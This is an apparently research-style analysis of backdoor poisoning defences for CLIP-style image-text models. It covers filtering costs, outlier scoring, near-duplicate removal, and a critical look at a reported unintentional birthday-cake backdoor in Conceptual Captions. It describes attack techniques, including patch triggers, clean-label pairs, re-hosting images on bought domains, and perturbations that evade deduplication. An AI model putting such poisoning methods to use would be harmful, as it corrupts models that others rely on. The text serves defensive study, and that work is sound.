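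How a dataset is built can also limit the attacker. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* describes how OpenAI searched for pairs matching about 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, for a total of 400 million. Poisoned pairs that match only the query "banana" could therefore make up at most 0.005% of the dataset. This cap would stop an attacker who needs 0.01%, unless the captions also match other queries, but not one who needs only 300 pairs.

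The LAION datasets start with a different check, which uses an existing CLIP model to drop pairs whose image and caption don't match. A photo of a dog with a trigger patch and a banana caption should fail this check if it is present when the maintainer builds the dataset. If the attacker later buys the domain that hosts an image and replaces the image, the pair has already passed, so whoever downloads the dataset has to run the check again. Clean-label pairs pass both times because their captions match their images, and they are also the hardest to detect with outlier scores.

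### What the two steps would cost

Scoring Huang and colleagues' 2.3 million pairs took one A100-hour, and the first training run took about 100. If both times grow in proportion to the number of pairs, scoring a billion pairs would take about 435 A100-hours and the first training run would take about 43,500. Nobody has measured either time at that scale, which is more than 400 times larger.

Other runs from the same two groups give similar results for the training step:

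| Run | Pairs | GPU-hours | Scaled to a billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, CC3M | 2.3 million | 100 (A100) | 43,500 |
| Huang and colleagues, CC12M | about 12 million | 400 (A100) | 33,000 |
| Carlini and Terzis, CC3M | 3 million | 100 (V100) | 33,000 |
| Carlini and Terzis, YFCC | 15 million | 600 (V100) | 40,000 |

The agreement is only rough, because the V100 is an older and slower chip than the A100. Huang and colleagues may also have undercounted GPU-hours. Their total of 16 for running all the detectors on one model is about the sum of the running times they list, which they measured on a machine with four GPUs. If they counted training time the same way, the true figure for a billion pairs would be four times as high, or about 174,000 GPU-hours.

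The first run would take 43,500 GPU-hours, or just under two days on 1,000 A100s. A company that trains models on a billion pairs can afford this, but a university group that only wants to check a public dataset probably can't. For all of LAION-5B, the same calculation gives about 254,000 GPU-hours for training and 2,500 for scoring.

These estimates assume a ResNet-50 and 30 passes through the data. With so many pairs, an encoder would learn ordinary images well in fewer passes, which would save most of the compute. But the encoder would also train on each poisoned pair fewer times, and the outlier scores seem to depend on it having learned the trigger. The minimum number of passes needed is an open question even for CC3M.

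A filter that uses ready-made encoders avoids the first run but may still need a lot of computing time. On their largest dataset, Li, Xiao and colleagues needed 79 to 107 minutes to compute embeddings and initial scores, depending on the encoder, and another 111 to 128 minutes to choose which examples to remove. Scaled linearly to a billion examples on the same hardware, the first step would take about three to four months and the second about four to five. A defender could spread much of the work over more machines. In their measurements, the time for the second step grew more slowly than the dataset, possibly because of fixed start-up time on the smaller datasets, but this can't continue indefinitely because the method has to process and sort every example.

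### Rare subjects in a small batch

Huang and colleagues compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs, however large the dataset is. For such a batch to contain 16 other images of the same subject on average, the subject has to make up about 0.8% of the dataset, which is nearly 8 million images in a billion pairs. Few subjects are that common, so the close neighbours of most images have to be pictures of related subjects. A photograph of an uncommon bird may have other birds nearby, but an unusual type of medical scan may have nothing similar in the batch.

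The percentage is the same for CC3M, but the consequences differ. A subject with 10,000 images among a billion pairs is as rare in a batch as a subject with 23 images in Huang and colleagues' copy of CC3M. A model learns little about a subject from 23 images, so losing them hardly matters. It could learn to recognise the subject well from 10,000, and a filter that discarded most of them might remove that ability. Average accuracy on ImageNet might not show the loss, because the subject may not be among its 1,000 classes.

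A larger reference set gives rare subjects more neighbours, but it also contains more poisoned pairs. The table shows how large the set must be to contain 16 images of a subject on average, and how many poisoned pairs a set of that size contains.

| Images of the subject among a billion | Number in a batch of 2,048 | Reference set needed | Poisoned pairs in it, 100,000 planted | Poisoned pairs in it, 300 planted |
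|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 | 1,600 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| 1 million | 2 | 16,000 | 1.6 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 160,000 | 16 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.6 million | 160 | 0.5 |

With k = 16, a poisoned pair looks isolated only if the reference set contains fewer than about 16 others like it. A reference set large enough to make the subject with 10,000 images look ordinary therefore makes an attack with 100,000 pairs look ordinary too. Changing k doesn't help, because the required size of the reference set changes with it. If a clean subject is rarer than the attack and has no related subjects nearby, an isolation score can't flag the attack without also flagging the subject.

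The last column is more encouraging because, against an attack with 300 pairs, the defender can use a reference set of 1.6 million and still find the poisoned pairs isolated. If a few hundred pairs are enough to attack a model trained on a billion, the defender should use a much larger reference set than Huang and colleagues' 2,048. But the defender doesn't know which of the two attacks to expect. Scoring each pair against both a small and a large reference set would cover both attacks, though the small set would produce more false positives.

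Filtering can also remove far more data from some sources than from others. Li, Xiao and colleagues ran their filter on a mixture of four clean datasets of equal size. It removed 41% of the pairs from CC3M, 26% from CIRR (an image-search dataset), and only 6% to 7% from two parts of COCO (a collection of everyday photographs). When they filtered clean CC3M by itself, it removed only 5%, so whether a pair looked suspicious depended heavily on what else was in the dataset.

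Their filter compares neighbourhoods across images and captions, so the percentages don't apply to SLOF or DAO. The underlying problem probably does, because a score based on neighbours also depends on the rest of the dataset. A web dataset mixes shops, news sites, hobby forums and many languages, and content from smaller groups is more likely to lack close neighbours. Li, Xiao and colleagues report removals by dataset, not by language, country or subject, and Huang and colleagues don't break theirs down at all. Before retraining, a defender could check for this problem by comparing the languages, web domains and subjects of the discarded pairs with those of the whole dataset.

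### Searching for neighbours among a billion points

Comparing a billion images with a reference set of 1.6 million would take about three hours on one A100 at its theoretical peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The ResNet-50 embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, so each comparison takes about 2,000 arithmetic operations. Real programs are slower, and Huang and colleagues' example code doesn't use the fastest way of computing distances because it is less precise. But the comparisons would still take little time compared with computing the embeddings.

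Using the entire dataset as the reference means comparing every image with every other, which would take about 1,800 A100-hours by the same calculation, or twice that if the captions also count as possible neighbours. The real figure could be several times higher. This isn't prohibitive for a defender who has already used 43,500 GPU-hours on the first training run, although Huang and colleagues write that the computation can be. Storage is a bigger inconvenience, since a billion image embeddings take up about 2 terabytes even with 16-bit numbers.

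Approximate neighbour search avoids most of the comparisons. One common approach divides the embeddings into thousands of groups, each with a centre. To find an image's neighbours, it compares the image with the centres and searches only the few closest groups. Another approach is HNSW, the graph search that DIFT uses. HNSW links nearby points in its bottom layer and has sparser layers with longer links above. The search starts in the top layer, moves towards the image in large steps, and takes smaller steps in the lower layers. Li, Xiao and colleagues use HNSW for datasets with more than 30,000 examples and exact search for smaller ones.

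Both approaches sometimes miss a true neighbour, for example one just across the border of a group that the program didn't search. The distances they find can therefore be too long but never too short, if the program compares the original embeddings and not compressed versions. For ordinary points, the effect on the k-distance is small. If the search misses two of the closest 18 points, it reports the distance to the 18th neighbour as the distance to the 16th, which makes the k-distance about 1% too long in a region of dimensionality 10.

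Errors that affect some points more than others would be a greater problem. A graph search can have trouble reaching a small, remote group of points, such as a cluster of poisoned images, because few links lead to it. If a search for a poisoned image's neighbors misses the others in its cluster, the image appears isolated, and a filter for dense clusters could miss it. A defender can estimate the size of this problem by planting a few hundred patched pairs before the first training run and comparing approximate and exact search results for those images.

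A search through the whole dataset, whether exact or approximate, also finds the other poisoned pairs, so it suits a filter that detects tight clusters better than it suits an isolation score with a small k.

### Removing near-duplicates first

Large web datasets contain many copies of the same picture, and dataset builders often remove them before training. Exact matching misses copies that a website has resized or compressed again. Newer methods compare embeddings instead. SemDeDup, which Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues published in 2023, is a well-known example, and NVIDIA includes a version of it in NeMo Curator, its software for preparing training data. It works in four steps:

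1. Compute an embedding for every image with an encoder that someone has already trained.
2. Divide the embeddings into many groups of similar images.
3. Within each group, compare all images with one another and mark those whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.
4. Keep one image from each set of near-duplicates and discard the others.

Removing pairs with near-duplicate image embeddings works well against the simplest form of targeted poisoning, in which the attacker adds hundreds of copies of one image. The copies have nearly the same embedding, so only one is kept, and one pair is unlikely to be enough for the attack to work. Adding random noise to each copy gets it past a filter for exact duplicates but should hardly change its embedding. But Carlini and Terzis argue that attackers will always find a way around duplicate detection. An attacker could replace the random noise with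 small changes calculated to push the copies' embeddings apart.

Removing near-duplicates should do very little against the patch attack. The attacker puts the patch on different photographs, and an encoder that has never seen the trigger embeds a patched dog near other dogs and a patched truck near other trucks. The second step probably puts them in different groups, so the method never compares them.

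With an encoder trained on the poisoned data, the patched images would probably fall into the same group, but deduplication would still keep most of them. Carlini and Terzis measured an average similarity of 0.78 between two random patched images. At a threshold of 0.95, for example, only unusually similar patched images would count as duplicates. Lowering the threshold below 0.78 would remove many more of them, but many clean photographs that merely show similar things would also count as duplicates. The clean-label attack is an intermediate case, because all its images show bananas and some may be near-duplicates even without the patch.

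An attacker might save effort by putting the patch on several copies of one popular photograph. SemDeDup would then keep only one image from all the patched copies and unpatched originals. It keeps the image farthest from the centre of its group, and the patch may make a poisoned copy slightly less typical than the originals. The attacker would lose most of the poisoned pairs, but the one that remained could replace a clean image.

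Removing duplicates is still useful preparation for outlier scoring. It eliminates most of the identical images that can reduce a k-distance to zero and make SLOF undefined. It also reduces large sets of placeholders to a few examples, so a density filter has fewer clean clusters to flag by mistake. But it raises the poison rate if it removes a larger share of the clean pairs than of the poisoned ones. If a billion pairs shrink to 500 million and all 100,000 patched pairs survive, the poison rate doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%.

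## The unintended backdoor reported in Conceptual Captions

Large groups of near-duplicates also occur in datasets that nobody has attacked. Huang and colleagues ranked the pairs in the ordinary CC3M dataset by DAO score, inspected the top of the list by hand, and found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They report that these pairs act as an unintentional backdoor, and that a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and releases CLIP models, has learned it too. Their tests show that an optimised pattern can make both models assign almost any photograph to the cake caption, but it is much less clear that the 798 pairs are the reason.

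### Placeholders and birthday cakes

Many of the top-ranked pairs contained placeholders for deleted photographs. Huang and colleagues explain on their project page that these photographs' URLs still work, so the downloader saves the placeholder with the old caption instead of dropping the pair. The number of placeholders in a copy of CC3M therefore depends on the download date.

The cake pictures all have the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Huang and colleagues put their share at about 0.03% of the dataset, which is low enough that a cake picture can look isolated in a small scoring batch.

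A placeholder image appears with many unrelated captions, so the model has no single caption to associate it with, but the cake images always appear with the same one. There are also more than three times as many cake images as the roughly 230 pairs that planted a working patch backdoor in the same dataset.

However, the cake pictures resemble one another as a whole, whereas the photographs in the patch attack share only the patch. The cake caption also seems to be true, so a model that learns to match it with pictures of birthday cakes has learned what its developers wanted.

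The repeated caption may come from how Google cleaned the dataset. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes replacing names with general words and removing places and some modifiers, so that "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" becomes "Crowd at a concert". This can make different captions identical. The cake caption seems to be missing a numeral before "icon", so the original texts may have described candles shaped like a 30, a 40 and so on.

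That is a guess, and one detail doesn't fit it well. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reports that the CC3M clean-up replaced digits with a # sign, which should have left a # in the caption. The clean-up also deleted expressions of time, and may have mistaken an age for one.

### Recovering a trigger

A researcher who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can paste it onto test images. Nobody designed a trigger for the cakes, so Huang and colleagues had to search for a pattern and a mask that would work on any image. As with a planted trigger, the mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each part of the image.

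The search works as follows:

1. Compute the embedding of the cake caption with the model's text encoder.
2. Apply the current pattern and mask to ordinary images and compute their embeddings.
3. Adjust the pattern and the mask, but not the model, so that these embeddings move towards the caption's.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times.
5. Apply the final pattern and mask to ImageNet photographs, and count how many the model assigns to the cake caption.

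For the last step, Huang and colleagues used all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. They added the cake caption to the usual 1,000 classes, so random guessing would choose it about 0.1% of the time.

The recovered trigger succeeded on 92.38% of the photographs with Huang and colleagues' own model and on 98.92% with the OpenCLIP model. As a control, they ran the search twice with a caption about a shark. The triggers from those searches succeeded 45.37% and 13.09% of the time.

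The controls are necessary because a search of this kind can succeed without any backdoor. An image encoder responds to many patterns that mean nothing to a person, and an optimiser can combine them into one that pulls most images towards a chosen caption. Unless CC3M also contains a large group of near-identical shark pairs, the 45.37% result arose this way. The right baseline for the cake results may therefore be close to one half rather than 0.1%.

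### Why the cake had a head start

The cake search started with a picture from the cake group as its pattern and a mask of 1 everywhere, whereas the controls started from random values. With that mask, the pattern covers each test photograph completely, so the model receives only the cake picture. Any model that can match a birthday cake to a caption about one would have a success rate near 100% before the search had changed anything.

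The success rate therefore means little without the size of the final mask. A model that describes a birthday cake and ignores the truck is behaving very strangely if the mask has shrunk to a small square in the corner. But if the mask is still 0.5 everywhere, the image is an equal blend of the cake and the truck, and many people would also mention the cake when describing it.

The starting point could affect the search's result even when the final masks are equally small. The search improves the pattern in small steps and tends to end at a good solution near where it began. Unlike random noise, a cake picture already contains shapes and colours that the model connects with the caption. Starting the shark search from a picture of a shark, with the same initial mask, would remove this difference.

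Using a shark also makes the control harder. ImageNet has separate classes for the great white shark, the tiger shark and the hammerhead, so a pattern that looks vaguely like a shark may push a photograph into one of those classes instead of to the target caption. ImageNet has no class for birthday cakes, so a pattern that looks vaguely like a birthday cake avoids this problem, although it could push some photographs into the candle class.

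Two runs are also too few for a reliable baseline. They had the same target but differed by 32 percentage points, so a third run might have reached 60% or 5%. A better comparison would use perhaps 50 target captions and report where the cake falls among them. Some of these should be about objects that, like the cake, have no ImageNet class of their own.

Repetition of the caption could also explain part of the gap. Over 30 epochs, the model trains on the cake sentence about 24,000 times, always with a similar picture, and could align the two very closely. Images that only partly resemble the cakes might then have an unusually high similarity to that sentence. This would be a real effect of the 798 pairs, but any other caption that CC3M repeats hundreds of times with similar pictures should produce it too. A control with such a caption would show whether the cakes are special.

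### Whether the OpenCLIP model saw the cakes

Huang and colleagues write that the backdoor in CC3M "has been injected into" the OpenCLIP model. But that model was trained on CC12M, which Google collected separately, so the claim can be true only if the cake images are also in CC12M.

This is plausible because Changpinyo and colleagues built CC12M with much the same procedure as CC3M but looser filters. For example, they accepted longer and narrower images, and captions of up to 256 words. Most pairs that passed the stricter filters should also pass the looser ones if the crawler finds them again. The two datasets evidently overlap, because Changpinyo and colleagues left CC3M's images out of CC12M for their own experiments, but this doesn't establish that the cakes are among the shared images.

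If they are, their captions are probably different. Changpinyo and colleagues replaced people's names in CC12M but otherwise kept the original texts almost unchanged. They note that numbers such as "10" and "2020" are very common in CC12M's captions but never occur in CC3M's. If the clean-up of CC3M removed a numeral from the cake captions, CC12M would still have it, and the OpenCLIP model might never have been trained on the exact sentence that Huang and colleagues used as the target.

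If all 798 cakes were in CC12M, they would make up about 0.006% of its 12.4 million pairs, roughly a fifth of their share of CC3M. Yet the trigger had a higher success rate on the OpenCLIP model, 98.92% compared with 92.38%.

This would be unexpected if the backdoor depended on how often the model sees the pairs, although earlier experiments suggest that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share. A simpler explanation is that models trained on more data are better at recognising birthday cakes. The two models probably also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't settle whether the trigger came from CC3M, but it gives little support to that idea.

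A researcher could easily check part of this by looking up the web addresses of the 798 pictures in CC12M's public list and searching its captions for birthday cakes with number candles. If only a few turn up, the OpenCLIP model must have learned to respond to the trigger in some other way.

### Backdoor, natural trigger, correlation or duplicate

The phrase "unintentional backdoor" could refer to several different things:

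| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Somebody altered the training data so that a trigger would produce a chosen output | A checkered patch on photographs with banana captions |
| Natural trigger | A pattern from unaltered data changes the model's output when somebody adds it to other images | A tennis ball pasted into a photograph of something else |
| Spurious correlation | A feature often accompanies a label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means | Water in photographs of boats |
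| Memorised near-duplicates | The model has seen a group of almost identical pairs so often that it has learned them as a unit | Hundreds of similar cakes with one caption |

A single case can fit more than one of these descriptions, because "planted" refers to intent and "natural trigger" refers to the pattern's effect on the model's output. Spurious correlations and memorised duplicates are possible reasons why a natural trigger works. Nothing reported so far suggests that anybody planted the cakes. The group certainly exists, but that doesn't establish whether the model memorised it or whether memorisation created the trigger.

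Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that planted triggers can't be told apart from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They worked with ordinary classifiers. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of something else pushed the classifier's prediction towards "cat". An unaltered dataset could plausibly include cats in hats, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag these photographs and not other unusual ones.

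They also show that an attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph is enough to make a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". They cite an earlier finding that deer antlers have the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

The tennis ball example has the same difficulty as the cake. A photograph with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain a tennis ball, so the answer is incomplete but hardly false. The hat is a clearer case because a hat on a dog is no evidence of a cat. The recovered cake trigger is like the tennis ball if it still looks like a cake, but it is closer to what people usually mean by a backdoor if it is a small patch that nobody would recognise as a cake.

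According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every defence therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not. Outlier detectors assume that poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation. Other defences make assumptions about the trigger, for instance that it changes the image only slightly. The cakes and placeholders fit the outlier detectors' assumption, although no attacker planted them.

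The argument applies to what a detector can infer from the training examples alone, and outside information can still help to establish intent. A defender could check whether the 798 cakes come from one seller of stock illustrations, and whether the files match the hashes that the dataset's maintainers later published. A match would show that nobody had replaced the picture since the maintainers published the hashes, but a mismatch would prove little.

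Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use "natural" in a different sense in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. They looked for everyday objects that could serve as triggers in ImageNet and in Open Images, a collection of pictures in which people have checked each object's labels. They built a network with a node for every kind of object, and linked two nodes if the objects appeared in the same photographs. An object makes a good trigger if it appears with many other kinds of objects and often enough with each of them.

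Jeans were one such object in Open Images, since they appear with guitars, skateboards, motorcycles and high heels. To create a backdoor, Wenger and colleagues gave the same wrong label to all the photographs that contained both jeans and one of these objects. The photographs were natural, but the relabelling created the false association. Without it, a photograph of a guitar next to a pair of jeans would have kept the label "guitar".

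By their criteria, the cake is a poor candidate for a trigger. To be one, it would have to appear in pictures of many different things that all had the cake caption, as the jeans do after relabelling and the patch does in a planted attack. The 798 pictures have similar content, so training on them does little to teach a model that the cake should override a guitar or a truck. The cake may still override them, but only because the model responds strongly to cakes in general or because of the repetition.

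### Training without the 798 pairs

The most direct test is to remove the cake pairs, train again, and search for a trigger in the new model. Khaddaj and colleagues provide a way to define what such a test measures. For a feature φ, they write g<sub>φ</sub>(k) for the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly k training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is the change from adding one more:

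$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A backdoor attack succeeds only if adding the poisoned examples changes the model's output a great deal. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger from a model trained on data that included 798 cake pairs, and measured a success rate of 92.38%. The cake pairs would account for most of that rate if a trigger recovered from a model trained without them succeeded 10% of the time, but for almost none of it if that trigger succeeded 90% of the time.

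Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the whole curve for a simple planted trigger, a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. They trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of the data and grouped them by how many of their training images had the square. The same experiment on CC3M would take about 5 million GPU-hours, at roughly 50 for each model trained on half the dataset. But answering the cake question mainly requires the two ends of the curve. Training three models with the cake pairs and three without would take about 600 GPU-hours, and the repeats would show how much the success rate varies between training runs.

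The researcher has to run the search from scratch on each model, with the same starting picture, number of steps and limit on the mask's size. Reusing the old trigger wouldn't be a fair test, because Huang and colleagues optimised it for a particular model and it might fail on another even if both respond equally strongly to cakes. The researcher should also remove cake pictures whose captions differ slightly from the repeated sentence, because the new model could learn much the same thing from them.

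A few other experiments would help to separate the possible explanations:

| Experiment | Expected result if the 798 pairs created the trigger | Expected result if cakes are simply easy to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Train without the cakes and search from a cake picture | Success falls sharply | Success stays high |
| Keep one cake pair out of the 798 | Success falls sharply | Success stays high |
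| Keep the original model and search from random values | Success may stay high | Success may fall towards the shark results |
| Search for a trigger for another object that has no ImageNet class, starting from a picture of it | Success is much lower than for the cake | Success is about as high as for the cake |

The first two experiments are the most informative because they change the training data. The others change only the search, and could give a misleading answer if it gets stuck. A researcher could test the search on the model that Huang and colleagues have released with a known patch backdoor. It should find a small pattern that makes the model label most photographs "banana". If it can't, its results for the cakes are hard to interpret.

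A simpler version of the first experiment may need no new training. Huang and colleagues had already trained several models on CC3M after removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores. The cakes rank near the top, which suggests that this removed many of them, though a researcher would have to check the count for each model. Searching for the cake trigger in those models would give an early indication of g(0), but Huang and colleagues report no such test. Nobody else seems to have published a replication or rebuttal of the cake finding since it appeared in 2025.

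If the success rate did fall after the removal, one more training run could show whether the repeated caption was responsible. The researcher would keep all 798 pictures but give each an accurate caption in different words, including the number on the candles. If the trigger disappeared after this change, it would have depended on the repeated caption; otherwise, it would have come from the pictures.
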